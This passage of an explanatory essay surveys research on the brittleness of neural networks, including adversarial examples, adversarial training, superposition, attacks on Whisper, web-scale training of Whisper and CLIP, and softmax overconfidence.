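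Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for this arithmetic to apply, because designers choose components, such as ReLU, that behave linearly over wide ranges and so make training easier. They tested this by computing changes as if the network were exactly linear around each picture. A network that normally made very few errors on handwritten digits got 89.4% of the altered ones wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The changes were visible, shifting pixels by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, but people could still read the digits. For a photograph from ImageNet, changing pixel values by the smallest step in the image format was enough to change the answer.

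They also trained networks on digits with random noise of the same maximum size. Those networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the altered digits, so training with random noise gave almost no protection.

The linear account also explains why adversarial examples carry over between networks. Only the general direction of the change matters, and networks trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights. When a deep network and a purely linear classifier both got an altered digit wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. *Universal adversarial perturbations*, a 2016 paper, describes a more extreme case, in which a single pattern changed a network's answer when added to most natural photographs. The same patterns also worked on other networks.

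However, the account is not literally true of deep networks. A ReLU network is made of many linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from a picture to its altered version crosses more of them than a path in a random direction does. This refutes the assumption as Goodfellow and colleagues stated it, but affects the arithmetic less, because pieces with similar slopes can add up to roughly a straight line.

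A more serious gap is that more pixels also provide more evidence. Suppose that in a typical cow picture each value differs from neutral by an amount s, in the direction its weight favours. The evidence for "cow" is then 150,528 × 0.01 × s. If s is 0.1, the log-odds are about 151, and subtracting 5.9 makes no practical difference. If s is 0.002, about half a brightness step, the log-odds are 3.0, and subtracting 5.9 reverses the answer. The classifier is vulnerable only if it relies on a pattern fainter than the change. Nobody would see such a pattern, but it could still be a reliable cue, because unrelated variation largely cancels when a classifier sums over so many values. So we need to know whether real photographs contain such faint patterns and whether networks use them.

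### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the answer to both questions is yes. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number. For two categories, with the label y equal to +1 or −1 and f averaging zero, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does after the worst small change δ:

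useful: E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

robust: E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

E is the average over the training distribution. An ear or a tail would normally be robust. The faint pattern in the example above is useful but not robust, since a change of 1/255 can reverse it.

To test whether networks use such features, the researchers built a training set in which nearly every label looked wrong to a person. They took each picture from CIFAR-10, chose one of the ten categories at random, and altered the picture very slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that category. Then they changed the label to match, so a dog might be labelled "ship" and a frog "truck".

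A new network trained only on this collection of altered, mislabelled pictures classified 63.3% of normal, correctly labelled pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a network trained on mislabelled pictures got 87.9% right, and one trained on the originals got 96.6%. Only the tiny alterations in the training pictures reliably matched the labels, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in normal pictures and help to classify them.

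A harder version of the experiment largely answers the objection that some visible information about the new category leaked into the altered pictures. Instead of choosing new labels at random, the researchers gave each category a fixed wrong label, for example labelling every dog "frog". Visible shapes now predicted the label perfectly in training, but would give the wrong answer for every normal picture. The network still got 43.7% of normal CIFAR-10 pictures right. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with fixed ones. The second figure is noticeably lower, but both are far above chance.

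Ilyas and colleagues conclude that networks are vulnerable because they use predictive patterns that people do not see. Ordinary training rewards any feature that lowers the loss, even one that a person could not name. Unlike the metal token on an X-ray, these patterns may well belong to the animal in the picture. They also remain predictive on new pictures from the same source. They count as a flaw only if we want the network to ignore changes that we cannot see.

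Some of the patterns may be less alien than this suggests. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the alterations computed for many different networks revealed shapes people could recognise, such as the outline of a frog. A single alteration looks like noise partly because it also contains details peculiar to one network.

### Training against the worst case

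If networks rely on fragile patterns because ordinary training rewards them, changing the reward should make them stop. Adversarial training does this by replacing the loss on each picture with the highest loss that any permitted change can produce:

min over w of (1/n) Σ max over δ of loss(f_w(x_i + δ), y_i)

For each training picture, the inner part searches for the small change δ that most increases the loss with the network's current weights w. Training then adjusts w to lower the loss on the altered pictures, and the search starts again with the new weights.

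In the linear example, one can work out the effect by hand. If every value may move by up to ε, a pattern of strength s spread over n values with weights of size m contributes n·m·s to the right answer, but the worst change takes away n·m·ε. What remains is

n · m · (s − ε)

With ε = 1/255 (about 0.004), a pattern of strength 0.1 keeps 96% of its value. A pattern of strength 0.002 now does more harm than good, so training pushes its weights towards zero. The classifier becomes more resistant to small changes but loses evidence that was useful on ordinary pictures.

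Crawford and colleagues measured both effects for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage of test pictures classified correctly when each pixel value could change by up to the stated amount.

| Largest change allowed | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 87.8 |
| 3/255 | 3.7 | 83.2 |
| 8/255 | 0.7 | 61.6 |
| 16/255 | 0.7 | 14.2 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy on pictures with changes of up to 8/255 from almost zero to 61.6%, but the error rate on unaltered pictures rose from 5.9% to 12.2%. The protection also weakened quickly when larger changes were allowed. Accuracy under attack, known as robust accuracy, is an optimistic figure, because the researchers count a picture as safe when their search finds no harmful change, and a better search might find one. However, they aimed to analyse the errors, not to set a record, so 61.6%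 is not the limit of what the method can do.

Making a network robust to small changes does not always reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Goodfellow's team found that adversarial training lowered a network's error on normal digits slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%. In a larger version of the network, it lowered the error on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Digits have strong, simple shapes, so a network probably loses little accuracy by ignoring fainter patterns. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial task for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds one that is accurate but not robust.

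### Patterns in the data or quirks of one network?

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that fragile patterns need not cause every adversarial example. Crawford and colleagues tried to find out how many they do cause by training four more copies of the attacked network with different random seeds. They reasoned that if an altered picture also changes the copies' answers, the alteration probably exploits a pattern in the data that all the copies learned. If it changes the answer of only the network it was made for, it exploits a quirk of that network, which they call an adversarial bug.

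The researchers measured how far each change moved the copies' average output, relative to the usual distance between normal pictures of the two categories. When changes were limited to 1/255, 64.3% of the successful ones moved the copies by less than a tenth of that distance. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The smallest changes therefore worked mostly through quirks, and larger ones through patterns that the copies shared.

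Alterations based on the quirks were also much easier to undo. When the researchers made altered pictures designed not to fool the copies, small random crops, rotations and changes of colour restored the right answer for about 86% of them, compared with less than 5% of ordinary adversarial examples. A network trained on the quirk-based pictures with their new labels got only 11.3% of normal pictures right, barely better than guessing, so these alterations contained almost nothing useful for recognising normal pictures.

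Training that favours weights whose neighbours also give a low loss removed most of the quirks, but did not increase the size of the change needed to exploit the shared patterns. Adversarial training roughly quadrupled that size. This is good evidence for two separate weaknesses, although Crawford and colleagues think real cases lie on a continuum between them. They also assume that copies trained with different seeds learn nearly the same patterns. That seems reasonable for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, but the pixelation results for ResNet-50 show that copies can differ a good deal.

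### Too many features in too few dimensions

Another account looks for the cause in how networks store information. A layer describes each picture by a list of numbers, and researchers often treat each feature as a direction in the space of those lists. ResNet-18's last list has 512 numbers, which leaves room for only 512 directions at right angles, yet an ImageNet classifier has to distinguish 1,000 categories. Networks seem to manage by letting directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. If v_i is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and a_i is how strongly the feature is present, the reading for feature j is

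a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j), summed over all other features i

The total that other features add to a feature's reading is called interference. Suppose 200 features each overlap with "cow" by 0.05. A normal picture might contain five of them at full strength, which adds 0.25 to the reading for "cow". An alteration that raises all 200 by only 0.1 adds 1.0, as much as a real cow would. Small changes to many features add up inside the network, just as small changes to many pixels do.

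Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that interference may even be the main cause of adversarial examples. In very small networks that had to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions, more superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. For ResNet-18 they had only indirect evidence. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild ResNet-18's internal numbers from a small set of active features. It did this more accurately when ResNet-18 had gone through adversarial training, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They could not change superposition directly in a network of that size, so they could not test whether reducing it would make the network more robust.

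In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) claim that interference between features is enough to cause vulnerability, though it is not the only possible cause. They built an artificial task in which they could compute the right answer after any change to the input. When the network had as many dimensions as categories, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When it had fewer, the successful changes closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between features. Networks whose overlaps differed from one training run to the next shared only 5% of their adversarial examples, but the share rose to 98% when correlations in the data forced the features into nearly the same arrangement.

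The researchers then trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, narrowing the last layer to two dimensions for the ten categories. The overlaps between categories predicted how an alteration would affect the scores of categories that the attack was not aimed at, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Strong weight decay could raise it to 0.79 without narrowing the layer, because the network then used only a few of its available dimensions. Interference in the last layer therefore explains a good deal when the network has few dimensions there, but much less when it has plenty, and classifiers with plenty are vulnerable too. Earlier layers may also have overlapping features, but researchers can't yet list those features reliably.

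Interference and fragile patterns may be parts of the same explanation. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, gave small networks 30 strong features and 70 faint ones. Under adversarial training, the networks dropped the 70 faint ones, so fewer features had to share space. This fits both accounts, but the design made the result very likely. The permitted change to the input was several times larger than any value a faint feature could take, so keeping those features could hardly have helped.

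The fragile-patterns account has the best evidence from real photographs, because it predicted the surprising result of training on mislabelled pictures. Gorton and Lewis suggest that interfering combinations of useful features could also explain that result, but they did not test this. The arithmetic of many small pushes is compatible with all of these accounts, because it explains how a small change can have a large effect but not which patterns the change exploits.

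### Deliberate noise in speech

Small changes can also add up in speech, since a second of audio typically contains 16,000 samples. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) compared the effects of random and deliberate noise on OpenAI's Whisper, which copes unusually well with ordinary changes in recording conditions. They also tested a recogniser trained only on LibriSpeech for comparison. The table gives the word error rate, in percent, on clean audiobook recordings and on the same recordings with noise added.

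| Recogniser | No noise | White noise, 0 dB | Deliberate noise, 35 dB | Deliberate noise, 40 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on LibriSpeech | 2.4 | 89.1 | 75.9 | 63.2 |
| Whisper small | 2.0 | 52.0 | 75.4 | 61.5 |
| Whisper small, English only | 1.9 | 46.1 | 67.2 | 53.9 |
| Whisper large | 1.6 | 32.6 | 45.3 | 34.1 |

White noise is random noise spread evenly over all frequencies. At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0 dB, it is as powerful as the speech. At 35 dB, the speech has about 3,200 times the power of the noise, which most listeners would barely notice. For Whisper small, this faint noise did more damage than white noise at 0 dB.

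Whisper small made far fewer errors than the LibriSpeech recogniser in white noise (52.0% against 89.1%), but about as many in deliberate noise (75.4% against 75.9%). Olivier and Raj conclude that Whisper's large and varied training set made it no more resistant to deliberate noise than a recogniser of similar size. The English-only version did somewhat better, but they tested only 75 recordings, so a difference of eight points is weak evidence. Whisper large did better still on both kinds of noise, but it got almost half the words wrong at 35 dB.

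Olivier and Raj could also make each version of Whisper transcribe a sentence of their choice in over half the recordings they tried on it. The multilingual versions first identify the language being spoken. Adding noise at 45 dB to mislead only this step raised the error rate above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, two languages that were scarce in Whisper's training data. English and Italian were less affected.

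Random noise can also serve as a defence. When Olivier and Raj added it to every recording before Whisper's base version processed it, the error rate under deliberate noise at 35 dB fell from 90.3% to 35.6%, but the error rate on recordings nobody had tampered with rose from 3.4% to 9.6%. Adding more random noise raised the two rates to 37.6% and 18.9%.

These experiments used the 2022 Whisper models, whose weights anyone can download. They do not show how the commercial recognisers of 2026 would respond, since an attacker would usually lack access to their weights.

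### Does any of this matter outside the laboratory?

Most of the experiments above favor the attacker, who knows all the weights, has time to compute a separate change for each input, and can edit the digital file directly. Olivier and Raj point out that their method could not be used on people as they speak, because it needs the finished recording and does not account for room acoustics.

The conditions for an attack are easier to meet when someone uploads a file to an automatic filter. If a platform uses a public model such as Whisper to search recordings for hateful speech, an uploader can alter the file beforehand, and no microphone or room will disturb the alteration. Olivier and Raj also cite other researchers' attacks that survive being played through the air or work in real time, though these were not attacks on Whisper.

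Keeping a network's weights secret offers only partial protection, because adversarial examples made for one network can also fool others. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) describes attackers who train a substitute network, or who only send queries to the target and study its answers. It also reports that researchers used CLIP to create altered images, which then had a high success rate against other large models that answer questions about images.

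Attacks on cameras in the physical world usually rely on changes that people can see, even if they don't recognise them as an attack. According to Gupta and Passerone, the most widely used attacks include printed patches and stickers attached to an object. A change of one brightness step would be unlikely to survive printing, distance and changing light.

Without an attacker, nothing lines up thousands of tiny changes with a network's weights. In the linear example, sensor noise of one brightness step moves the log-odds by 0.015, while an attacker's change of the same size moves them by 5.9. Adversarial examples therefore don't explain well why speech recognisers fail on children or image classifiers fail on rotated chairs. The fragile patterns behind many adversarial examples could still matter in everyday use. Blur or heavy compression might erase a pattern that averages half a brightness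 step, and a network that relies on it would then lose some of its evidence.

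## Does training on more varied data remove the brittleness?

Many of the failures described so far come from gaps in the training data. The stars never appeared at the top left, few of the cows stood on sand, and few of the voices belonged to children. The most direct response is to collect data with fewer gaps. Around 2021, developers began doing this on a large scale by taking captioned pictures and transcribed speech from the web instead of paying people to label a curated collection.

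### A recogniser trained on the web

OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio, compared with about 1,000 in a typical academic collection. Roughly 438,000 hours were English speech, 117,000 covered 96 other languages, and 125,000 paired foreign speech with an English translation. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe keeping the variety in the sound but trying to remove it from the transcripts. They discarded transcripts that looked like the output of other speech recognisers, such as those entirely in capitals or without commas. They also dropped most recordings whose transcripts were in a different language from the speech.

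They then tested Whisper on standard collections without training it on any of them. The table compares its word error rate (WER, in percent) with that of a version of wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser trained first on audio without transcripts and then on LibriSpeech.

| Test recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| LibriSpeech, harder | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| TED talks | 10.5 | 4.0 |
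| Common Voice | 29.9 | 9.0 |
| Telephone calls (CallHome) | 34.8 | 17.6 |
| Interviews with African American speakers | 35.6 | 16.2 |
| Dinner parties | 65.8 | 25.5 |
| Meetings, distant microphone | 67.6 | 36.4 |
| Average of all 13 tests except clean LibriSpeech | 29.3 | 12.8 |

Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 have about the same error rate on clean audiobooks, but on other test sets Whisper makes fewer than half as many errors on average. Its advantage is smallest on the harder LibriSpeech recordings, which are closest to wav2vec 2.0's training data. Whisper still gets more than a third of the words wrong when the microphone is across the meeting room from the speaker.

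Tests with added noise gave a similar result. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with 14 recognisers whose training data included LibriSpeech. Many did better than Whisper when the noise was faint, but all did worse once pub chatter brought the signal-to-noise ratio below 10 dB.

The comparison may slightly overstate Whisper's advantage. The researchers checked only one test collection, the TED talks, for overlap with the training data, so Whisper may have been trained on some of the other test material. They also wrote the software that standardizes spelling and formatting before scoring, and they developed it by examining cases where harmless differences counted as Whisper errors. The software lowered the error rate by up to half on several collections. But they applied it to both systems, and neither problem seems large enough to produce a gap of 16 points.

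Training on audio similar to the test recordings still has advantages. Whisper had an error rate of 13.6% on multilingual recordings from the European Parliament, while its best rival reached 8.1%. Radford and colleagues suspect that the rivals did better because they had trained on a lot of parliamentary audio.

### What sixteen times as much data buys

Whisper's training data contained thousands of hours of some languages and very little of others, so the researchers could ask how the error rate depends on the amount. For each language they compared the hours of transcribed speech in training with the WER on Fleurs, a collection in which people read the same sentences in many languages. On logarithmic scales the points lay near a straight line, which accounted for 83% of the variation. Its slope implies that WER halves for every 16-fold increase in data. Because 2 is the fourth root of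 16, this amounts to

WER ≈ c · h^(−1/4)

where h is the number of hours and c is a constant. To cut the error rate to a quarter, from 40% to 10%, takes 4⁴ = 256 times the data. A language with 10 hours and a WER of 40% would need 160 hours to reach 20%, 2,560 to reach 10%, and 40,960 to reach 5%. The last figure is more than a third of what Whisper had for all 96 languages other than English put together.

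The line compares different languages, so it doesn't show exactly how adding data would affect any one of them. Most of the languages with a lot of data are Indo-European, and training on one probably improves results on the others. Whisper did worse on Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean than their hours of data would predict. The hour counts can also be misleading. Whisper's data for translating Welsh came to a surprising 9,000 hours, but most of it was English speech that the language detector had misidentified as Welsh.

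Radford and colleagues also trained a medium-sized Whisper model on random samples of the full collection. A random sample keeps the same mixture of speakers and recording conditions, so only the amount of data changes. The table gives some of the average error rates, in percent.

| Hours of training data | English | Many languages |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5 | 92.4 |
| 13,621 | 14.4 | 56.6 |
| 54,486 | 10.9 | 36.4 |
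| 681,070 | 9.9 | 29.2 |

The first 16-fold increase, from 3,405 to 54,486 hours, cut the errors by more than half in both columns. The remaining 12.5-fold increase would have almost halved them again under the fourth-root rule, but it lowered them by only 9% in English and 20% across languages. The researchers say the network may have been too small, or trained too briefly, to make use of so much data. They also say speech recognition may be approaching the point where more data of this kind no longer helps.

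The top row suggests that variety isn't enough without a large amount of data. With 3,405 hours of varied web audio, the English error rate was about the same as wav2vec 2.0's average on a very similar set of tests. With 13,621 hours, it was half that.

### The size of the network

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) tested recognisers on 114 disturbances, including background noise, echo, changes of speed and pitch, and special effects. It added real recordings of accented speech, meetings and dinner parties. Its main score, where lower is better, is the rise in WER over clean speech divided by an estimate of how badly the disturbance harms the sound, so a failure on slightly degraded speech counts for more.

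The large version of Whisper came first among the English recognisers with 13.0, although its error rate on clean speech was only middling. A large wav2vec 2.0 model scored 42.4. This looks like another success for varied data, but Whisper's base version scored only 33.6, and it had trained on the same 680,000 hours as the large one. It has 74 million weights, compared with 1.55 billion. HuBERT XL, a much bigger network than Whisper base, scored 33.5 after learning from about 60,000 hours of speech without transcripts. Across all the recognisers, Shah and colleagues found that larger models tended to be more robust, even than smaller ones with considerably more training data, and that the number of training hours had only a minor influence. (The HuBERT family was an exception, because its larger version was no more robust.)

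That finding weakens the case for varied data less than it may seem to. The recognisers differed in design and training method as well as in size, so the trend is only a correlation. Hours of audio are also a poor measure of variety. The 60,000 hours behind HuBERT and the large wav2vec 2.0 models came from audiobooks, and after thousands of hours, more recordings of people reading aloud add few new rooms or ways of speaking. These models were especially weak on accents, echo and social gatherings. The result for Whisper base is harder to explain away. The large version had also trained for longer and with extra measures against overfitting, but the medium version had not. The medium version learned from the same data as the base version, has about ten times as many weights, and scored 15.4. Apparently, a small network can't make full use of varied data.

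The benchmark also shows that a good score on familiar tests is a poor guide to performance on other tests. Nvidia's Canary ranked first on a public leaderboard where Whisper large ranked tenth, but Canary ranked fifth on this benchmark. In Spanish, Canary had the lowest error rate on clean audiobooks, at 3.2%, but accented speech raised that rate by 205 percentage points.

When the researchers computed noise to mislead each recogniser on each recording, the order almost reversed. The error rate rose by 31 points for the large wav2vec 2.0 model and by 54 for Whisper large, which is consistent with the earlier evidence that Whisper's training gave it little protection against deliberate noise.

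### CLIP on the shifted ImageNet tests

In vision, the counterpart of Whisper is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures with their captions from the web. It consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, the other does the same for a piece of text, and training makes the lists similar for a picture and its own caption. If s_ij is a scaled measure of how similar picture i is to caption j, the loss for picture i is

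−ln [ exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij) ]

with the sum running over all the captions in the batch, and there is a matching loss for each caption. A loss of this type, which rewards matching pairs and penalises mismatched ones, goes by the name of contrastive loss. To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a short text for each category, such as "a photo of a tabby cat", and picks the text most similar to the picture. CLIP therefore needs no ImageNet training pictures.

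OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*, compares the model with ResNet-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50 that, unlike CLIP, was trained on ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of pictures each model labelled correctly.

| Test | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| New ImageNet photographs (ImageNet-V2) | 64.3 | 70.1 |
| Household objects in odd positions (ObjectNet) | 32.6 | 72.3 |
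| Sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | 25.2 | 60.2 |
| Art, toys and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 37.7 | 88.9 |
| Photographs chosen for difficulty (ImageNet-A) | 2.7 | 77.1 |

The last row exaggerates the difference because ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 had got wrong, and a ResNet-101 was likely to fail on them too. The other rows don't have this problem. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted pictures. Adapting CLIP to ImageNet's training pictures raised its ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 percentage points but did not improve its average accuracy on seven shifted tests.

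CLIP's gains also depend on the kind of shift. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) confirms them for natural shifts, but reports that CLIP was no more robust than the corresponding ImageNet-trained networks on ImageNet-C, which adds artificial corruptions such as blur and static. One mid-sized CLIP labelled 68.4% of clean pictures correctly and 43.9% of corrupted ones. The older ResNet-50's accuracy dropped further, from about 76% to 39%, so whether CLIP looks more robust depends on which network it is compared with.

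### Which ingredient made the difference?

CLIP was trained on far more pictures than earlier classifiers, and they came from a different source. It also learned from captions instead of category labels, used a contrastive loss, and let people choose the wording of the categories after training. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to isolate the effect of each difference in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They measured effective robustness, which is the accuracy on shifted pictures beyond what accuracy on ImageNet predicts.

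Earlier researchers trained networks on random subsets of a dataset and found that smaller subsets lowered accuracy on both familiar and shifted images, but the networks stayed on the usual line relating the two. The number of training images alone could therefore explain why CLIP is accurate, but not why its accuracy on shifted images is so far above that line.

Testing the effect of captions was harder because no dataset had both captions and ImageNet labels. Fang and colleagues made one by tracing 463,622 ImageNet training pictures back to Flickr and recovering the photographers' titles, descriptions and tags. They trained one network on the pictures with this text and another on the same pictures with category labels. The two networks were about equally robust, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the caption-trained network with CLIP's already trained text encoder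 made it more accurate but no more robust.

They also ran an experiment on nearly 15 million Flickr pictures, a dataset on which CLIP training does produce robustness. They first trained a network on the pictures alone. They then trained it again on the roughly 11% of pictures whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet category, using that name as an ordinary label. The network reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A full CLIP trained on the same pictures with their captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two were about equally robust.

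The wording of the categories affected accuracy considerably. But none of the more than a hundred variations raised effective robustness more than replacing some of CLIP's answers with random guesses could. Guessing is equally bad on both kinds of picture, so it makes a network look more consistent. Contrastive losses didn't help either. Several networks that used them on ImageNet pictures had little or no effective robustness.

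The training distribution, meaning which pictures the network sees, was the only factor whose change made a large difference in these experiments. Captions help indirectly, since they let developers use millions of varied pictures that nobody has sorted into categories. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) similarly reports that CLIP models trained on various web collections were robust, while those trained on ImageNet pictures with captions were not.

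The argument is weakest on accuracy. The networks trained on the recovered captions classified only about 31.5% of ImageNet pictures correctly, and the argument depends on the assumption that captions would still make no difference at CLIP's accuracy of 76%. A more basic limitation is that "the training distribution" covers many properties of the data, so it doesn't identify which one matters. CLIP may have learned from its pictures what dogs look like in general, or its training data may simply have included many drawings of dogs.

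### Has CLIP generalised, or has it seen more?

ImageNet-Sketch was designed to differ from ImageNet, which consists almost entirely of photographs. But the web is full of sketches, so a model trained on web pictures may have trained on similar images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) describes the first systematic attempt to correct for this similarity. The researchers found near-copies of 3.1% of the test sketches in LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures, but of only 0.04% in ImageNet's training pictures. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly labelled 69% of the sketches that had a duplicate in its training data, but only 35% of those that had nothing similar there.

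To measure the effect on the overall score, the researchers combined 200 million LAION pictures with ImageNet's training pictures. For each test picture, they found the most similar ImageNet training picture and removed every LAION picture that was more similar. The remaining LAION pictures were no closer to the test pictures than ImageNet's were. For ImageNet-Sketch, this required removing 8.3 million pictures.

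Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained CLIP from scratch without the pictures that closely matched the test pictures, and its accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, would score about 14% on sketches, so the close matches accounted for about 5 of the 36 points between CLIP and such a network. Accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5% on ImageNet-R and hardly at all on ObjectNet. The researchers concluded that similarity to the test pictures could not be the main reason for CLIP's success, and that CLIP had learned more general features because its training data was large and diverse.

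A year later, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), by members of the same group, reached a much less favourable conclusion after removing a whole style instead of individual matches. The researchers sorted 19,000 LAION pictures by hand into photographs, renditions (sketches, paintings, graphics with flat or simplified textures) and ambiguous cases, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They set the classifiers to accept a picture only when about 98% reliable, which left 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which contained pictures of the wrong kind. Then they trained CLIP on different collections of 57 million pictures each. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on the cleaned tests.

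| Training pictures | Tests with photographs | Tests with renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in training, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions. The missing renditions are very likely the cause, because adding clear renditions to the photographs restored the score (second row), even without the ambiguous pictures that a random sample also contains. Accuracy on photographs barely changed. The relative loss on renditions was about the same with 4 million training pictures as with 57 million, so the researchers see no sign that it would disappear with more.

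The two studies' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. The first study removed sketches that closely resembled a test sketch but kept other sketches. According to the second, at least 6.4% of the pictures left after the removals for all the tests, or more than ten million, were renditions. So a network trained on many drawings can label a drawing unlike any of them, but one trained on hardly any does badly on drawings in general. The first network may be combining what it learned about dogs from photographs with what it learned about sketching from pictures of other things. The 2023 paper raises this possibility and leaves it open. The later experiment doesn't settle it, because its mixed collections included drawings of all sorts of objects.

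The later paper calls the robustness of web-trained models an illusion. That is fair for drawings, where the usual scores had led people to overestimate it, but too strong for photographs. On ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and the new ImageNet photographs, the CLIP trained only on photographs had as much effective robustness as one trained on all of LAION. This robustness may also come from having seen similar images in training, since the web presumably contains many photographs of chairs lying on their sides. That is hard to check by removing all such images, because "object in an unusual position" is much harder to define than "drawing". Even on renditions, 17.8% accuracy is far better than guessing, and the more photographs a network had trained on, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy.

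### Wide coverage and the cases that remain

Someone who needs a classifier for drawings cares about its error rate on drawings, and has little reason to care whether it generalises to them or has trained on millions of them. The same is true of a hospital that needs dictation software to work in a noisy ward. Whisper and CLIP lowered error rates on a wide range of inputs at once. In terms of the error bound from the first section, varied data brings the training distribution P closer to the distribution Q in use. So far, this has reduced errors more than most attempts to get more out of a narrow dataset.

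The objection is that there are always more kinds of input, and the remaining ones are increasingly rare. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the k-th most common kind of input occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(4/3), and that a system can handle a kind once it has seen ten examples of it. Covering the thousand most common kinds takes about 360,000 examples and leaves about 8% of inputs uncovered. To halve that share, the system has to cover eight times as many kinds. The rarest of these is 8^(4/3) = 16 times as rare as before, so it takes 16 times as many examples, or about 5.8 million. I chose the exponent to match Whisper's rule across languages, and the match doesn't show that Whisper's errors arise in this way. But any distribution with a long tail of rare kinds gives a similar pattern, in which steady progress requires rapidly increasing amounts of data.

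The example also assumes that the system learns nothing about one kind of input from another. If the system did learn across kinds of input, as CLIP apparently does when it labels unfamiliar sketches, it would need less training data. The two sides disagree about how much less, and the amount probably varies from one shift to another.

CLIP correctly labelled only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection. Its developers found almost nothing resembling these digits among its 400 million training pictures. Small networks that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on such digits in 2014 got more than 99% right. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the CLIP developers' paper, concludes that CLIP does little about the underlying brittleness and that its approach amounts to hoping that a large enough collection will leave nothing out. To test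 models on images their training data is unlikely to cover, *LAION-C*, a test from 2025, uses artificial distortions that should be rare on the web.

The commercial speech recognisers of 2026 do well on some of the shifts that caused problems for earlier systems and badly on others. In the WildASR tests, most of them, including multimodal models such as Gemini 3 Pro, handled echo well when people read aloud in English, but none did well on children's speech. Uneven coverage in the training data is a plausible reason, because the web has plenty of speech recorded in echoing rooms and probably much less transcribed speech by small children. Testing this would require removing one type of speech from the training data and retraining, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with drawings, and only the companies that hold the data can do that.

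## Why do systems answer confidently when the input is beyond them?

However much data developers collect, a system will still receive inputs unlike any of it. A person can then say "I don't know", but a standard image classifier doesn't have that option. A speech recogniser may output a fluent sentence when nobody spoke.

### Why the probabilities always add up to 100%

The last layer of an image classifier computes a score z for each category. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

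p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A classifier's probabilities add up to 100% across its categories for every picture. If its only categories are cows, camels and horses, and someone shows it a bicycle, it still divides the full 100% among those three.

| Picture | Scores (cow, camel, horse) | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 5, 2, 1 | 93.6%, 4.7%, 1.7% |
| Bicycle | −3, −6, −7 | 93.6%, 4.7%, 1.7% |

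The bicycle's scores are all eight points lower, as we would hope. But softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the common factor exp(−8) cancels and the classifier gives "cow" a probability of 93.6%. The training loss uses these same probabilities, so it doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores either. Three equal scores would give each category 33%, but the classifier is never trained to produce them for a bicycle because no training picture shows one. A fourth category, "something else", would help only to the extent that its training examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs the classifier later receives.

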